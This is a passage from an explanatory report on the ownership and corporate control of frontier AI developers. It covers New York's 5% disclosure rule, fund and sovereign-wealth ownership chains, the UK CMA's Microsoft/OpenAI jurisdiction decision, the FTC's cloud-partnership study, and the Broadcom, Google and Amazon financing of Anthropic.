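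This could happen without anyone hiding anything, since large funding rounds have many participants and stakes below 5% are a normal result. For listed companies, federal securities law partly addresses the problem by adding together the stakes of investors who agree to act as a group. Section 1428 has no such provision. If one person was the real owner of two of the ten stakes, that person would beneficially own 9.8% and belong on the list, but the developer would have to discover the connection before it could list them.

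Another difficulty is that section 1428 doesn't specify whether an "interest" in a developer means votes or a share of its value. The two are separate in the special share that belongs to Anthropic's founders. That share is an interest of zero if value counts, but if votes count, its 50.1% just passes New York's 50% threshold for a listed company. Federal securities rules treat the power to vote shares as a form of beneficial ownership, and New York officials could reasonably do the same. The same question applies to Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes but far less of the equity.

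Counting votes would put the founders' holding company on Anthropic's list. It might not put any individual founder there, since an equal seventh of 50.1% is only about 7%. The list would probably leave out the Long-Term Benefit Trust whether it counted votes or profits, because the trust has no general vote and no share of the profits. But the trust elects four of the seven directors, so it controls the company by Means's test.

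Britain's register of "people with significant control" would handle this better because it covers anyone who can appoint or remove a majority of a company's directors, as well as anyone with more than 25% of its shares or votes. New York could collect similar information without new legislation, because a disclosure statement must contain whatever information the office requires. The office could ask about voting power, rights to appoint directors and agreements between investors.

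### Funds and governments behind the shareholder

A developer's registered shareholder is often a pooled investment vehicle, a fund that collects money from many investors and invests it together. The fund's manager usually decides how to vote the shares, while the investors receive most of the profits. In Means's terms, the manager has control and the investors have ownership, so even an honest answer to "who is the beneficial owner?" may depend on whether the question is about control or ownership.

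Each fund between a developer and its final owner makes that owner harder to identify. Suppose a fund owns 8% of a private developer. A second fund supplied 70% of the first fund's money, and a foreign government's investment company supplied 95% of the second fund's money. The foreign government then has a claim on 5.3% of the developer's profits (0.08 × 0.70 × 0.95), just over New York's threshold. But the developer deals only with the first fund's manager, who may know about the second fund but not who supplied its money. The developer could therefore in good faith name only the first fund.

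American rules mostly identify the people who run funds. According to GAO, venture capital funds and some other private funds don't have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but their advisers must report who owns and controls the advisory firm. That information doesn't show whose money is in the fund. The Treasury wrote a rule that would require certain investment advisers to guard against money laundering and report suspicious activity, then postponed it from January 2026 to January 2028.

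Governments have missed important owners in this way before. Private funds had obscured a Russian oligarch's majority stake in an American voting management firm until it came to light in 2018, according to Open Ownership. The firm hosted Maryland's voter registration system, and state officials learned of the stake from the FBI.

GAO describes a fraud case in which a former law firm partner used fake private equity funds in the British Virgin Islands to launder about $400 million. He told banks that the money came from wealthy families, and moved it through accounts in the Cayman Islands and Ireland. He deceived the banks even though they had a duty to check their customers. An AI developer raising money generally has less of a duty to check its investors.

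Frontier developers have had trouble with intermediaries. In the summer of 2025 the trading app Robinhood gave European customers tokens linked to the value of OpenAI. Robinhood had a stake in an investment vehicle with exposure to OpenAI, so its customers were several steps away from the company. OpenAI said that the tokens weren't equity and that it hadn't approved them. In August it warned the public about other firms offering unauthorised access to its shares. A developer in that position would struggle to give New York a complete list of the people whose investments depend on its value.

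Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, create a different problem because the chain of ownership ends with a government. The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report individuals, which fits poorly when a stake belongs to Singapore or Qatar. New York's wording suits these funds better because it covers "persons or entities", but the 5% threshold is high for companies of this size.

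In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. GIC, which invests for Singapore, was one of the two lead investors, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, was one of several co-leads. All the investors in the round together received only 7.9% of the company. A state that put in $10 billion would have received 2.6%, and New York would not have required Anthropic, even as a private company, to name that state unless it already had a large holding.

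MGX has also invested in OpenAI and in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The public knows about these investments mainly because the companies chose to announce them. A state with small stakes in several developers can stay below a threshold that applies to each developer separately.

### What foreign regulators can learn about Chinese developers

Information about who owns Chinese developers varies a lot depending on whether they are listed on a stock exchange. Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong, and its filings name its largest shareholders. Zhipu and MiniMax, two smaller developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish prospectuses first. Foreign officials can read all of these documents without asking the Chinese government.

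DeepSeek has not had to publish a prospectus. China's public company registry lists registered shareholders, and in early 2025 its records showed that DeepSeek was controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who also co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer. The registry doesn't reveal private agreements or whether a registered shareholder holds shares for someone else. Since November 2024 China has also required companies to report their beneficial owners, but that database is for Chinese authorities and financial institutions, so a foreign regulator would need their cooperation.

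American disclosure law adds little. The remaining federal duty applies only to foreign companies that have registered in a US state, and a company can publish a model on the internet without registering. New York's rule applies only above its compute and revenue thresholds. By the usual calculation, DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of the compute threshold. A later model could exceed that threshold, but New York would still have to enforce its law against a company in Hangzhou.

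Even a complete list of shareholders would be a poor guide to the Chinese state's influence. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with the right to appoint one of its three directors. A 5% disclosure threshold would miss this stake. The government can also put pressure on companies in which it owns nothing, so a foreign regulator who found that Liang owned all of DeepSeek still wouldn't know whether he was free to ignore officials.

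### Cost, privacy and confidentiality

The Treasury defended its exemption mainly on grounds of cost. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "eliminating a burdensome reporting requirement for millions of law-abiding business owners", as quoted in Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026). This argument is reasonable for a family restaurant but weak for frontier developers. There are perhaps ten of them in the country, and all have lawyers who already keep detailed ownership records. Tracing the investors behind each fund would cost more, but the developer could pass that work to the funds by making disclosure a condition of investing.

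Privacy is a more serious concern. Ownership registers can contain birth dates and identity numbers as well as names, and the European Union's highest court ruled in 2022 that giving the general public access to them interfered too much with people's privacy. That is a good reason to be careful about publishing the information, but a weak reason to keep it from regulators, who can hold it confidentially, as FinCEN did.

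Investors have commercial reasons for secrecy too. A fund may not want rivals to see its strategy, or may have promised its clients confidentiality, and some would prefer to invest where they don't have to be disclosed. It is hard to say how many would leave. Anthropic's share offering in November attracted plenty of buyers after the company had published its largest shareholders, but those buyers had accepted the rules of a public market. A foreign state that invests through three layers of funds may be more sensitive to disclosure.

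In a post, dornamoini argues that a company that much of the economy relies on should publish what listed companies publish, whether or not anyone can trade its shares. dornamoini proposes basing the requirement to file existing federal reports on measures such as valuation, revenue or capital raised, as well as the number of shareholders. This would need no new agency and would make public a company's accounts and major contracts along with its owners' names.

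Open Ownership adds that exemptions tend to shift abuse to whatever is exempt, and that investigators use ownership data when they have it. In a roughly six-month pilot in 2024, about 100 federal staff ran 1,700 searches of FinCEN's database, although fewer than a fifth of the expected companies had filed.

Supporters of disclosure can expect too much from a list of owners. Congress once obtained a very good list for the Pennsylvania Railroad, but it didn't identify anyone who controlled the company. OpenAI will have to name Microsoft in its statement to New York if Microsoft owns 5% or more, but section 1428 doesn't require OpenAI to give the size of the stake, or to describe Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models or the cloud services OpenAI buys from Microsoft.

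## Why did Britain take 15 months to decide whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in Britain, has read the contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI that New York's list of owners will leave out, along with many of the two companies' internal documents. It began asking questions in December 2023. On 5 March 2025, it announced that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it, so the CMA had no jurisdiction to review their partnership. The CMA published its full decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), that April with parts blacked out.

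### Five days in November

A crisis at OpenAI prompted the inquiry. At the start of November 2023, the non-profit that controlled the company had six board members. Three were OpenAI executives: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were independent. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, found out less than an hour before the public did.

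On 19 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. The next day, a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a petition threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. On the morning of 21 November, Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any who wanted to join. OpenAI announced Altman's return that evening. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it.

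Microsoft had no vote on any of this but seemed to have got the result it wanted. CMA officials thought there was a reasonable chance that Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI and that competition would suffer. For example, it might keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud providers or from companies that sold competing office software. On 8 December the CMA invited comments from anyone with an interest.

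After reading the internal messages, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver". The board's reasons for dismissing Altman were unrelated to Microsoft, which barely spoke to the directors afterwards. OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition. Altman passed on Microsoft's views about the new board, but they were not decisive. But the CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support.

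This account describes who did what reasonably well, but it is less informative about how much power Microsoft had. The job offers were credible partly because Microsoft already had the data centres and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have carried on with much the same work. Under Means's test, control belongs to whoever can choose a majority of the board, but here people with no right to choose directors forced out two of them within days.

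### Three levels of control

British merger law recognises three levels of control over a company's "policy", meaning its strategy and how it behaves in the market. The lowest is material influence, the ability to sway another company's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice, and legal control usually takes more than half the votes. A 25% stake generally gives material influence, according to Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK’s competition regime* (2026), and a smaller one can be enough if it comes with a board seat. The CMA can review a deal when a company reaches one of these levels or moves up to a higher one.

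Microsoft reached the lowest level of control in July 2019, when it invested $1 billion. The CMA did not investigate, because the AI industry was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. The CMA has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, starting when the deal happens or when the important facts become public, whichever is later. That deadline passed well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

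In February 2023, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about a further investment of $10 billion. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because it thought that Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and that the new agreements had not changed this.

An inquiry in 2019 might still have failed because OpenAI had no UK products. The CMA also needs the target to have substantial UK sales, or the two companies to supply at least 25% of some product in the country. So Microsoft gained its influence while OpenAI was probably too small for the CMA to act, and it was too late for the CMA to act once OpenAI became important.

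By December 2023, the CMA therefore had to show that Microsoft had moved up to de facto control. Suppose someone could measure influence from 0 to 100, with material influence starting at 20 and de facto control at 80. The CMA could review a deal that took an investor from 15 to 25, because it crossed a threshold, but not one that took an investor from 25 to 75, even though the second investor gained five times as much influence. The CMA's finding puts Microsoft in the upper part of the range between the two thresholds.

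### Money and board seats

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI but had few formal rights over it. Its vetoes were mostly the kind any large financial investor gets. The agreements of 2019 and 2021 let it appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. After the crisis it gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, then gave that up in July 2024.

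The CMA learned more from the internal documents than from the contracts. Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. An official who checked only votes and board seats would have missed this.

Microsoft's financial influence also had limits, which became clearer during the inquiry. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from Microsoft and other investors, including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and arranged a line of credit with several banks. Both made it less dependent on Microsoft's money. The non-profit's board grew from four members to ten, and Altman was the only executive on it.

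The CMA couldn't take account of OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, because in March 2025 nobody knew how large a stake Microsoft would get or what rights would come with it. OpenAI carried out the plan that October.

### The new compute terms of January 2025

For years Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of compute. OpenAI had to host all its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and buy a series of supercomputers that Microsoft developed for it. The CMA found that this gave Microsoft a way to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI. Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

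On 21 January 2025, more than 13 months after the CMA began asking questions, Microsoft announced new terms with OpenAI. OpenAI would still have to offer Microsoft its orders for new computing capacity first, but it could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft didn't supply. Microsoft also allowed it to build more capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. On the same day, OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX that proposed to invest an initial $100 billion in AI infrastructure for OpenAI. Microsoft remained the only supplier of compute for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build its models into their software.

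The new terms mattered a great deal to the CMA's decision six weeks later. It wrote that it had reached its conclusion "particularly in light of recent developments" that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute. But it thought Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

The CMA did not say whether it would have found de facto control under the old terms. It did not need to, because it was judging the partnership "in its current form". Even if Microsoft had controlled OpenAI for part of 2023 or 2024, the result would have been the same.

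The companies may have changed their terms partly in response to the inquiry, according to *Open and shut?*, an analysis of the case by the law firm Macfarlanes. They also had a commercial reason, since OpenAI's demand for compute was growing fast. For several of the new terms, the CMA's footnotes cite letters that the companies sent in October 2024, so officials seem to have known of those terms about three months before the public did.

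If the inquiry did encourage the change, it helped reduce Microsoft's control over OpenAI without a ruling. But Microsoft made no binding promise. An authority can impose conditions on a merger it finds harmful, whereas the CMA had no jurisdiction, so it couldn't stop the companies from going back to the old terms. It could only open a new inquiry if Microsoft's control later seemed to increase.

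### Licences and consent

Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI kept the same rights for itself and had sole rights to some technology, including anything that counted as artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most tasks).

The contracts also required consent for certain activities. Early in the inquiry, Microsoft and OpenAI both gave the CMA an account of how these consent clauses worked. Officials later found "numerous instances" in the internal documents that apparently didn't fit that account.

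In early 2023, for example, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration never went ahead, and the other company seems to have built its own product using OpenAI's API. In the same period, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices, and the two reached a deal.

Microsoft gave the CMA further examples of OpenAI's independence. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, aimed at Microsoft's own business customers, and in May 2024 it connected ChatGPT to Google Drive, which competes with Microsoft's OneDrive. The CMA agreed that OpenAI had sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests, for example by finding new investors and sources of compute. It concluded that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. Macfarlanes infers that such specific examples will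 be important evidence in future cases.

ChatGPT Enterprise is better evidence of OpenAI's independence than the Apple deal, because Microsoft would presumably have preferred not to face a new competitor for its customers. The CMA wrote that Microsoft "seems to have been content" with the Apple deal, so the deal doesn't show that OpenAI could have gone ahead over Microsoft's objections. De facto control depends on what a company is able to do, and a controller can leave many decisions to the business it controls.

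### What the CMA blacked out

The CMA removed parts of the decision at the companies' request to protect commercial secrets, so readers often can't see the facts behind its conclusions.

| Subject | What the CMA published | What it blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights as an investor | Microsoft has a particular right besides its limited votes | What the right is |
| OpenAI's dependence | OpenAI described Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs" | The inputs, and what the position was |
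| Microsoft's strategy | Senior managers prepared a strategy paper in August 2023 | The options they considered |
| Compute | Microsoft's conduct affected OpenAI's sales | What Microsoft did |
| Dropped plans | OpenAI decided against pursuing something in late 2024 | What it was |

The most important missing detail may be what right Microsoft held. In a footnote about OpenAI's planned restructuring, the CMA reports OpenAI's complaint that Microsoft had an incentive to use an unnamed right as leverage. The CMA describes the right as a type of investor protection and says the way Microsoft may have used it is consistent with a high degree of influence. The right sounds like a veto or something close to one, but outsiders can't be sure, nor can they check whether the CMA was right to stop short of finding control.

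### Other partnerships, and the view from Brussels

The CMA looked at four other AI partnerships in 2024. Counting the OpenAI case, it found it had no jurisdiction in four of the five, according to the law firm Weil.

An inquiry could be quick when the facts were simpler. The CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) took 23 days from the invitation to comment to the decision that Microsoft's deal with Mistral, a French developer, did not qualify. The CMA accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral, but explained that a supply contract could create such influence if it locked a developer in. The CMA also found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. A main reason was that Google's agreements to supply Anthropic with compute and distribute its models were not exclusive.

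The exception was Inflection, a chatbot developer whose co-founders and most other staff moved to Microsoft in 2024. Microsoft did not buy the company, but the CMA decided that the staff, their know-how and a licence together amounted to part of a business. It therefore had jurisdiction, and it cleared the deal that September because Inflection was not a strong competitor. If OpenAI's staff had carried out their threat to join Microsoft in November 2023, the same reasoning would probably have applied, and the CMA would have had a merger to review. But Microsoft's offer succeeded without anyone having to move.

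While investigating Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, the CMA came across a side letter between Anthropic and Google. The companies had signed it in October 2022 and updated it in August 2024, but had never made it public. The CMA argued that this restarted its four-month deadline for the Google partnership, which would otherwise have passed. Weil criticizes this because the letter's contents don't appear to have mattered to the final decision. Still, the episode shows that even a well-reported partnership can include an agreement that regulators don't know about.

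The European Commission had already reached a similar conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI. In June 2024, Margrethe Vestager, then its competition commissioner, announced that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control over OpenAI, but that the Commission would ask more questions about the exclusivity clauses under its separate rules on anti-competitive agreements. EU merger law applies only when a buyer gains "decisive influence", a higher threshold than material influence. The influence that both Microsoft and the CMA dated to 2019 would therefore not have met the EU test, even if the Commission had examined it immediately.

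### Did politics affect the result?

Critics of the decision pointed to its timing. In January 2025 the British government removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because it was unhappy with his response to its request for ideas to promote economic growth. His interim replacement was Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK. In February the government told the CMA to prioritise "pro-growth and pro-investment interventions". The CMA made its decision in March. Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove said that Big Tech had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*.

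Joel Bamford, the CMA official who signed the decision, replied that it concerned only jurisdiction and was not "a clean bill of health". He wrote that the CMA had to work within the limits Parliament had set, and that the inquiry took so long because the relationship between the companies kept changing. The decision contains no finding on whether the partnership harms competition.

Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity in the same month that Bokkerink lost his job, so either event could explain why the CMA finished when it did. In 2024, while Bokkerink was still its chair, the CMA had decided that it lacked jurisdiction over other AI partnerships, which is evidence against a sudden change of policy.

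There is also some support for Foxglove's view. At this early stage the CMA did not have to prove that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, only to believe that this "may be the case". It decided that even this lower standard was not met, despite its evidence of a high degree of influence. Macfarlanes thinks the facts supported the decision but adds that the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a contentious review when ministers were focused on growth. Nobody has published evidence that ministers intervened in the case. But when a legal test leaves this much to judgement, political pressure could change a decision without showing in the reasoning.

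### Slow answers and an unclear test

The CMA's first-phase review has a legal limit of 40 working days, but that period starts only once officials decide they have enough information. They announced on 4 March 2025 that they did and issued the decision the next day, so the inquiry formally lasted one day and the previous 15 months counted as preparation.

Part of the delay came from the companies' answers. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. In September 2024, nine months into the inquiry, it described Microsoft's position over the five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. Microsoft acknowledged material influence but denied control. By then OpenAI was probably negotiating with Microsoft over compute and its own restructuring, which gave it a motive to stress Microsoft's power. It may earlier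 have had a motive to play that power down, so officials couldn't simply take its word either time.

The CMA had to check these accounts against many internal documents. The reference numbers on Microsoft's files run past 600,000, though these may count pages rather than documents. But the CMA could legally require both companies to answer its questions, and it did so repeatedly. By the end, it knew far more about this partnership than the public knows about most such partnerships. Missing information therefore mainly delayed the CMA's decision.

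The legal test was a more lasting problem. The CMA wrote that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, and that each can exist to a greater or lesser degree. Even with every document, officials had to decide how much influence amounts to control. The test also required them to judge a relationship that was changing as they examined it.

The deadline mattered even more. Microsoft agreed that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, which would have met the control test in a timely review of a large enough company. The rival explanation, that governments know who holds power but can't act, fits well here, because the CMA identified a company with a great deal of influence over a leading frontier developer but could not legally examine the consequences as a merger.

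Without a deadline, any investor in a start-up that became successful could face a merger inquiry many years later, and some would invest less. But a deadline works badly for partnerships that start small and grow through a series of new contracts. Other laws can avoid the problem. Since 2025 the CMA has been able to regulate a company with "strategic market status" in a digital activity, a status that depends on the company's market power rather than on whether it has recently gained control of another company. The US Federal Trade Commission studied the same partnership without having to decide who controlled OpenAI.

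### What has changed in British merger law

A law that took effect in January 2025 gave the CMA another way to review mergers. It applies when one company has UK sales above £350 million and supplies at least 33% of some product in the country, and the other has a connection to Britain. This helps when a large company buys a small one that sells little. The law would not have changed the outcome for OpenAI, because it still requires a change of control.

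Since then the trend has been to limit the CMA's discretion. The CMA published revised guidance on its jurisdiction in October 2025. In January 2026 the UK government's *Refining our competition regime* proposed a closed list of factors the CMA could consider when assessing material influence or de facto control. The list covers shareholdings and votes, board seats, vetoes over strategy, access to confidential information, and commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements. The government acknowledged that the boundaries of control can be unclear in strategic partnerships.

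Ministers included a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead further UK competition reforms to proceed under competition reform* predicts that the closed list of factors will make little practical difference, because the CMA already relies on them. The bill would also abolish the independent panels that decide in-depth merger cases and give the work to committees of the CMA's board and outside experts. In a House of Lords debate the day after the speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *King’s Speech Debate* (2026), one speaker warned that this could increase political influence over decisions. Abolishing the panels would not have affected the OpenAI case, which never reached one. The CMA supports most of the reforms. At the end of October the UK government was still analysing responses to its consultation.

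The proposed list would not make it much easier to tell material influence from de facto control, because the same factors apply to both. It also has no obvious place for Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff, which started the inquiry. The offer was not a shareholding, a board seat, a veto, access to secrets or a contract with OpenAI.

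## How much influence do chip and cloud suppliers gain through their contracts?

Google rents computing power to Anthropic, owns 13.4% of its stock and has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in funding. It also buys Anthropic's models and competes with the company through Gemini. Google has no general voting rights at Anthropic, so any influence it has comes from its contracts and from Anthropic's need for its chips and money.

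Other suppliers also invest in their customers. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, seven chip and cloud companies bought $26 billion of its non-voting shares in a private sale, according to Zinner. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

| Company | Supplies Anthropic with | Owns shares | Offers further finance | Builds rival models |
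|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud capacity, TPU chips | 13.4% | Up to $10 billion | Yes |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity, Trainium chips | 14.6% | Up to $15 billion | Yes |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity | Yes, size unclear | None reported | Yes |
| Broadcom | Leased TPU chips | Bought about $1 billion | Up to $42 billion | No |
| SpaceXAI | Capacity on Nvidia chips | None reported | None reported | Yes |

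### Money that returns to the supplier

Suppose the cloud provider of Larch, the hypothetical developer, buys $1 billion of Larch's shares on condition that Larch spends $800 million on its cloud. Over the next few years, Larch pays the $800 million back to the provider as rent for computing power. If supplying that power costs the provider $500 million, it makes $300 million on the rent, so the shares cost it a net $700 million. Larch gets the computing power and $200 million to spend as it likes.

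Critics call such deals circular and worry that a supplier's own money can come back as revenue and make demand look stronger than it is. Larch's deal is still a real exchange of computing power for a stake in the company. The provider gains influence because Larch can't spend the $800 million at a rival cloud and will probably have to ask the same provider for more when the money runs out.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

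The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, examined three partnerships between cloud suppliers and AI developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. In January 2024 it sent all five companies compulsory orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents and written answers for a study even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. The FTC asked about influence, including each company's part in its partner's decisions on product launches, prices and hiring.

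The FTC's technology staff published the results on 17 January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. According to public figures collected in the report, the cloud companies had invested $24.3 billion, with $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. In return, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, so Google was due to receive more than it had invested. OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft was publicly described only as "billions".

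One of the cloud companies claimed publicly that separate teams made the decisions about its investment and its cloud contract separately. FTC staff found internal documents suggesting that several of the companies saw investments and cloud contracts as linked. One cloud company reasoned that it had little to lose, because it could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

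The staff also found rights that affected how developers ran their businesses. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The venture capitalist Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years.

Besides Microsoft's exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI, some terms restricted what a developer could sell and where. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model itself before the model was available on its partner's cloud, and could not keep substantially better models for its own customers. Such terms give the cloud company modest but direct control over releases, because it doesn't have to threaten the developer.

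The cloud companies also learned a lot from these deals. One saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Few developers could take over their cloud provider's work, but in November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, claimed that Microsoft could continue OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared, because it had the rights, people, compute and data.

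### What the FTC left out

The public version of the report often doesn't identify the companies. The FTC combined or anonymised information to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, so many findings refer only to "at least one" partnership. Readers therefore can't tell whether it was OpenAI or Anthropic that had to wait for its partner's cloud before releasing a model. The FTC also blacked out the subjects on which one cloud company had a say and some of the ways partners shared revenue. It reported that some discounts were much larger than advertised ones, but not how large.

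The report makes no finding about whether anyone broke the law or the partnerships harmed competition. All five commissioners voted to let the staff publish it, according to the FTC's announcement. But two, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, objected to the section on possible consequences, which covers access to chips and talent, the cost of switching clouds, and sensitive information.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) accepted most of the report's facts and wrote that it "leaves no doubt" about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI products and markets. She suggested that the FTC might next examine whether contracts between such companies include terms that restrict free speech. The commissioners largely agreed about who had influence but disagreed about why it mattered. Ferguson became the FTC's chair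 three days later.

The study was also soon out of date. The companies had supplied information only up to September 2024, and four days after publication Microsoft announced that OpenAI could buy compute from other suppliers. Still, the FTC described three partnerships within a year, which is less time than the CMA needed to examine one.

### Broadcom as landlord and lender

The contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus in October 2026 name the companies and give many of the amounts. The largest financing agreement among them is with Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPU chips and has agreed to lease some to Anthropic. According to Rijo, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of the rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. Anthropic receives no cash from the notes, so Broadcom is in effect lending it the rent.

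The notes carry interest of 9% a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. A $1 billion rent payment made this way would become a debt of about $1.31 billion after three years. If Anthropic issued the note while in breach of the agreement, the rate would be 13% and the debt would reach about $1.47 billion.

The Broadcom notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic上市文件披露：博通将提供最高420亿美元融资* (赵, 2026). They could cover about a third of a five-year TPU lease worth $125.2 billion. If Anthropic missed certain payments or broke certain promises, it might have to pay much of what it owes on the lease immediately and could lose access to the notes just when it needed them. In the prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that Broadcom's position as both supplier and lender creates potential conflicts of interest, which could affect Anthropic's access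 to compute.

Means acknowledged that some companies are so deep in debt that their bank dictates policy. Anthropic is far from that position. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its stock offering and the private sale, so it may not need the notes at all. Broadcom's rights as a lender would matter most if Anthropic's revenue fell while its rent stayed the same.

Another deal makes it harder to say who owns the machines. On the day Anthropic's prospectus came out, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described a new company, existing only for this deal, that will borrow money, buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Three banks are arranging part of the loan, and Blackstone, an investment firm, is providing another part. Broadcom has promised to support the chips' resale value, up to the amount the banks are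 arranging. The new company will own the chips, and its lenders may have more say than Broadcom if Anthropic stops paying.

### Google's revenue targets and Amazon's milestones

Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic could request until December 2030. The additional money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and partly on conditions in its compute agreements with other companies. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, Google can defer the funding tied to it.

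Google then bought another $10 billion of shares in the November private sale, which reduced the conditional funding to $10 billion. This probably weakened Google's influence. It can still defer up to that amount, but Anthropic now has more than ten times as much from its share sales. Anthropic also says it has always exceeded the revenue targets.

Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each available once Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. Amazon supplies that capacity, so it may have some influence over how soon Anthropic reaches the milestones. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but these caps do little to limit the stakes because each investor can waive its own cap unilaterally. This may explain how Amazon's stake came to exceed 12%.

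Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. To find out, an official would need emails and meeting notes like those the CMA and the FTC read, and companies don't have to file those with a prospectus.

### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $276 billion to $895 billion, mainly because they measure different things. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the lowest total, which adds up the minimum amounts Anthropic must pay Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) even if it doesn't use the capacity.

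*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion of future leases. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* covered deals from that period, which preceded the share sale. A tracker described in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's signed contracts at $671.5 billion, counting the maximum when a contract allows spending "up to" some amount.

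The highest figure comes from Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November, which lists about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The total had been blank a week earlier. In the same week, the stated minimum for Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

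These totals overlap, so adding them would count some contracts twice. A company can also end up paying far less than a contract's maximum. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029, but from early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. If either did so at the first opportunity, Anthropic would pay roughly $20 billion from December 2026 onwards.

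The most useful measure of suppliers' influence is how much Anthropic must pay under contracts it can't freely cancel, which AIStockWire puts at $441.7 billion. Anthropic can still end its contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft if that company seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

### What a company may black out

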